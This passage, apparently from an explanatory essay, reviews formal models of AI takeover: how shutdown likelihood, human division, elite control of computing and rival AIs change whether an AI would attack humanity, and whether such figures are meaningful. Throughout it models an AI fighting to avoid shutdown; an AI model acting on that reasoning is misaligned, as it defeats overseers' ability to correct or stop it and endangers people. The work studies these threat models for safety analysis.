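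The model assumes that only one authority can shut the AI down. If ten could, each with an independent 1 percent chance of doing so per period, the chance that at least one would do so is 9.6 percent per period. The AI would then attack unless the cost exceeded about 89 units. In this case, division makes attack more attractive because more authorities could shut the AI down, even though it does not weaken humanity's defences.

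The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which removes the benefit of human strength. If the attempt is instead free but may fail, and failure leaves the AI with nothing, we can calculate how united humans must be to deter the AI, with R = 99 and E = m = 1.

| Chance of shutdown per period | AI attacks if its chance of winning exceeds | Coordination needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
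| 1% | 51% | 1% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 49% |

Even a weakly coordinated humanity can deter an AI that expects to be left running, because that AI has a lot to lose, but one that expects to be shut down soon will attack even when it is unlikely to win. People who intend to shut a system down therefore need far more unity than people who intend to live with it. *Formal Analysis* also warns, but does not prove, that rival human groups might compete for an AI's loyalty by promising it rewards, which could give a peaceful system a motive to fight.

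#### Who has something the AI needs

The bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* implies a much sharper penalty for division. Splitting humanity in two reduces its strength in a contest by some fraction, but in this model it removes all of humanity's bargaining power if the two groups are identical and either can supply what the AI depends on. Each group can win the sale by asking for slightly less than the other, so the price falls until the seller does no better than if bargaining had failed. A coalition that controlled the whole supply could charge for its full value.

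The paper also gives an example in which an elite of 5 percent of people controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. It rates the AI's independence from humans and its concern for their welfare, called alignment, on scales from 0 to 1. Even with no alignment, the elite stays better off than before AI until independence passes 0.92. For everyone else to be better off than before AI, alignment must be 0.81 when independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when independence is 0.9.

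An average for all of humanity can hide a large difference between groups. The elite would have little reason to make sacrifices for a common defence while its own position was secure, and by the time it needed help, other people might have no leverage left to contribute. The gap depends on the example's assumptions that the rest of the population has less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more from conflict. If they matched the elite in both respects, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

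Division among AIs can also protect people. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that humans could move between rival AIs, which would stop any one of them from taking too much. Even an AI with no rivals might leave people enough to stay productive if it planned to keep taking from them. An AI with no lasting interest in humanity might pay in advance for goods that it could not steal because nobody had made them yet. The worst outcome in his model requires an AI that thinks only of the short term and that humans can neither punish nor escape.

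These protections need different amounts of unity. People can move to a rival AI separately. Punishment is harder, because whoever carries it out bears the losses while everyone shares the benefit. In Thompson's simplest case, humans as a group choose whether to sanction an AI that steals. If instead ten states shared the damage equally and one had to act alone, the sanction would be worthwhile for that state only if its losses from imposing it were less than a tenth of the total damage. Withholding future production has a similar weakness, since the AI could buy from whoever broke the strike.

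### Whether such numbers are worth having

There is a strong case that these calculations do more harm than good. The inputs allow break-even figures from a fraction of a percent to more than 100 percent, so a figure of 9.1 percent looks more precise than it is. Readers will remember the figure and forget that it holds only if the AI is no more effective than people. A government that heard humanity could waste 90 percent of its strength without losing might decide that it needed no agreement with its rivals, which would reduce the coordination its safety depended on.

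The objection also applies to the model's form. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human levels of power because strategic models are not useful when power is extremely unequal, as when people step on an ant-hill. Setting E at 10 or 50 describes a capable enemy, but a far superior AI might act in ways that no ratio of efforts could represent. Even careful formal work contains arbitrary numbers. *Formal Analysis* counts an AI's incentive to attack as significant only if attacking would gain it at least 5 percent, a threshold the paper calls "somewhat arbitrary".

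The best case for the calculations is that people who refuse to write the numbers down still rely on them. Anyone who says humans would be safe because they hold 99 percent of the world's resources is making assumptions about E, c and m. Writing out the formula makes those assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them.

*Human-AI Mutualism* shows how comparing versions of a model can be informative even when its numbers are not credible. It solves its model for 16,384 combinations of inputs, once with an AI whose goals can absorb ever more resources as it becomes more capable, and once without that assumption. About 42 percent of the combinations require near-perfect alignment with the assumption, and none do without it. The paper warns that such shares "are not probabilities", since they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. But the difference between the versions identifies the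 assumption that matters most, and it would be less sensitive to the choice of ranges than the 42 percent figure.

The objection is convincing against using c* as a forecast, but much weaker against using the formula to check an argument. Suppose someone claims that a 4-to-1 lead and 50 percent coordination would give humanity a 90 percent chance of surviving. If E is 1, humans have twice the AI's effective effort, so the claim requires an m of at least 3.2. That is close to Hwang's estimate for the Second World War, but more than four times his estimate for the earlier European battles. If E is above 2, the claim is false for every value of m.
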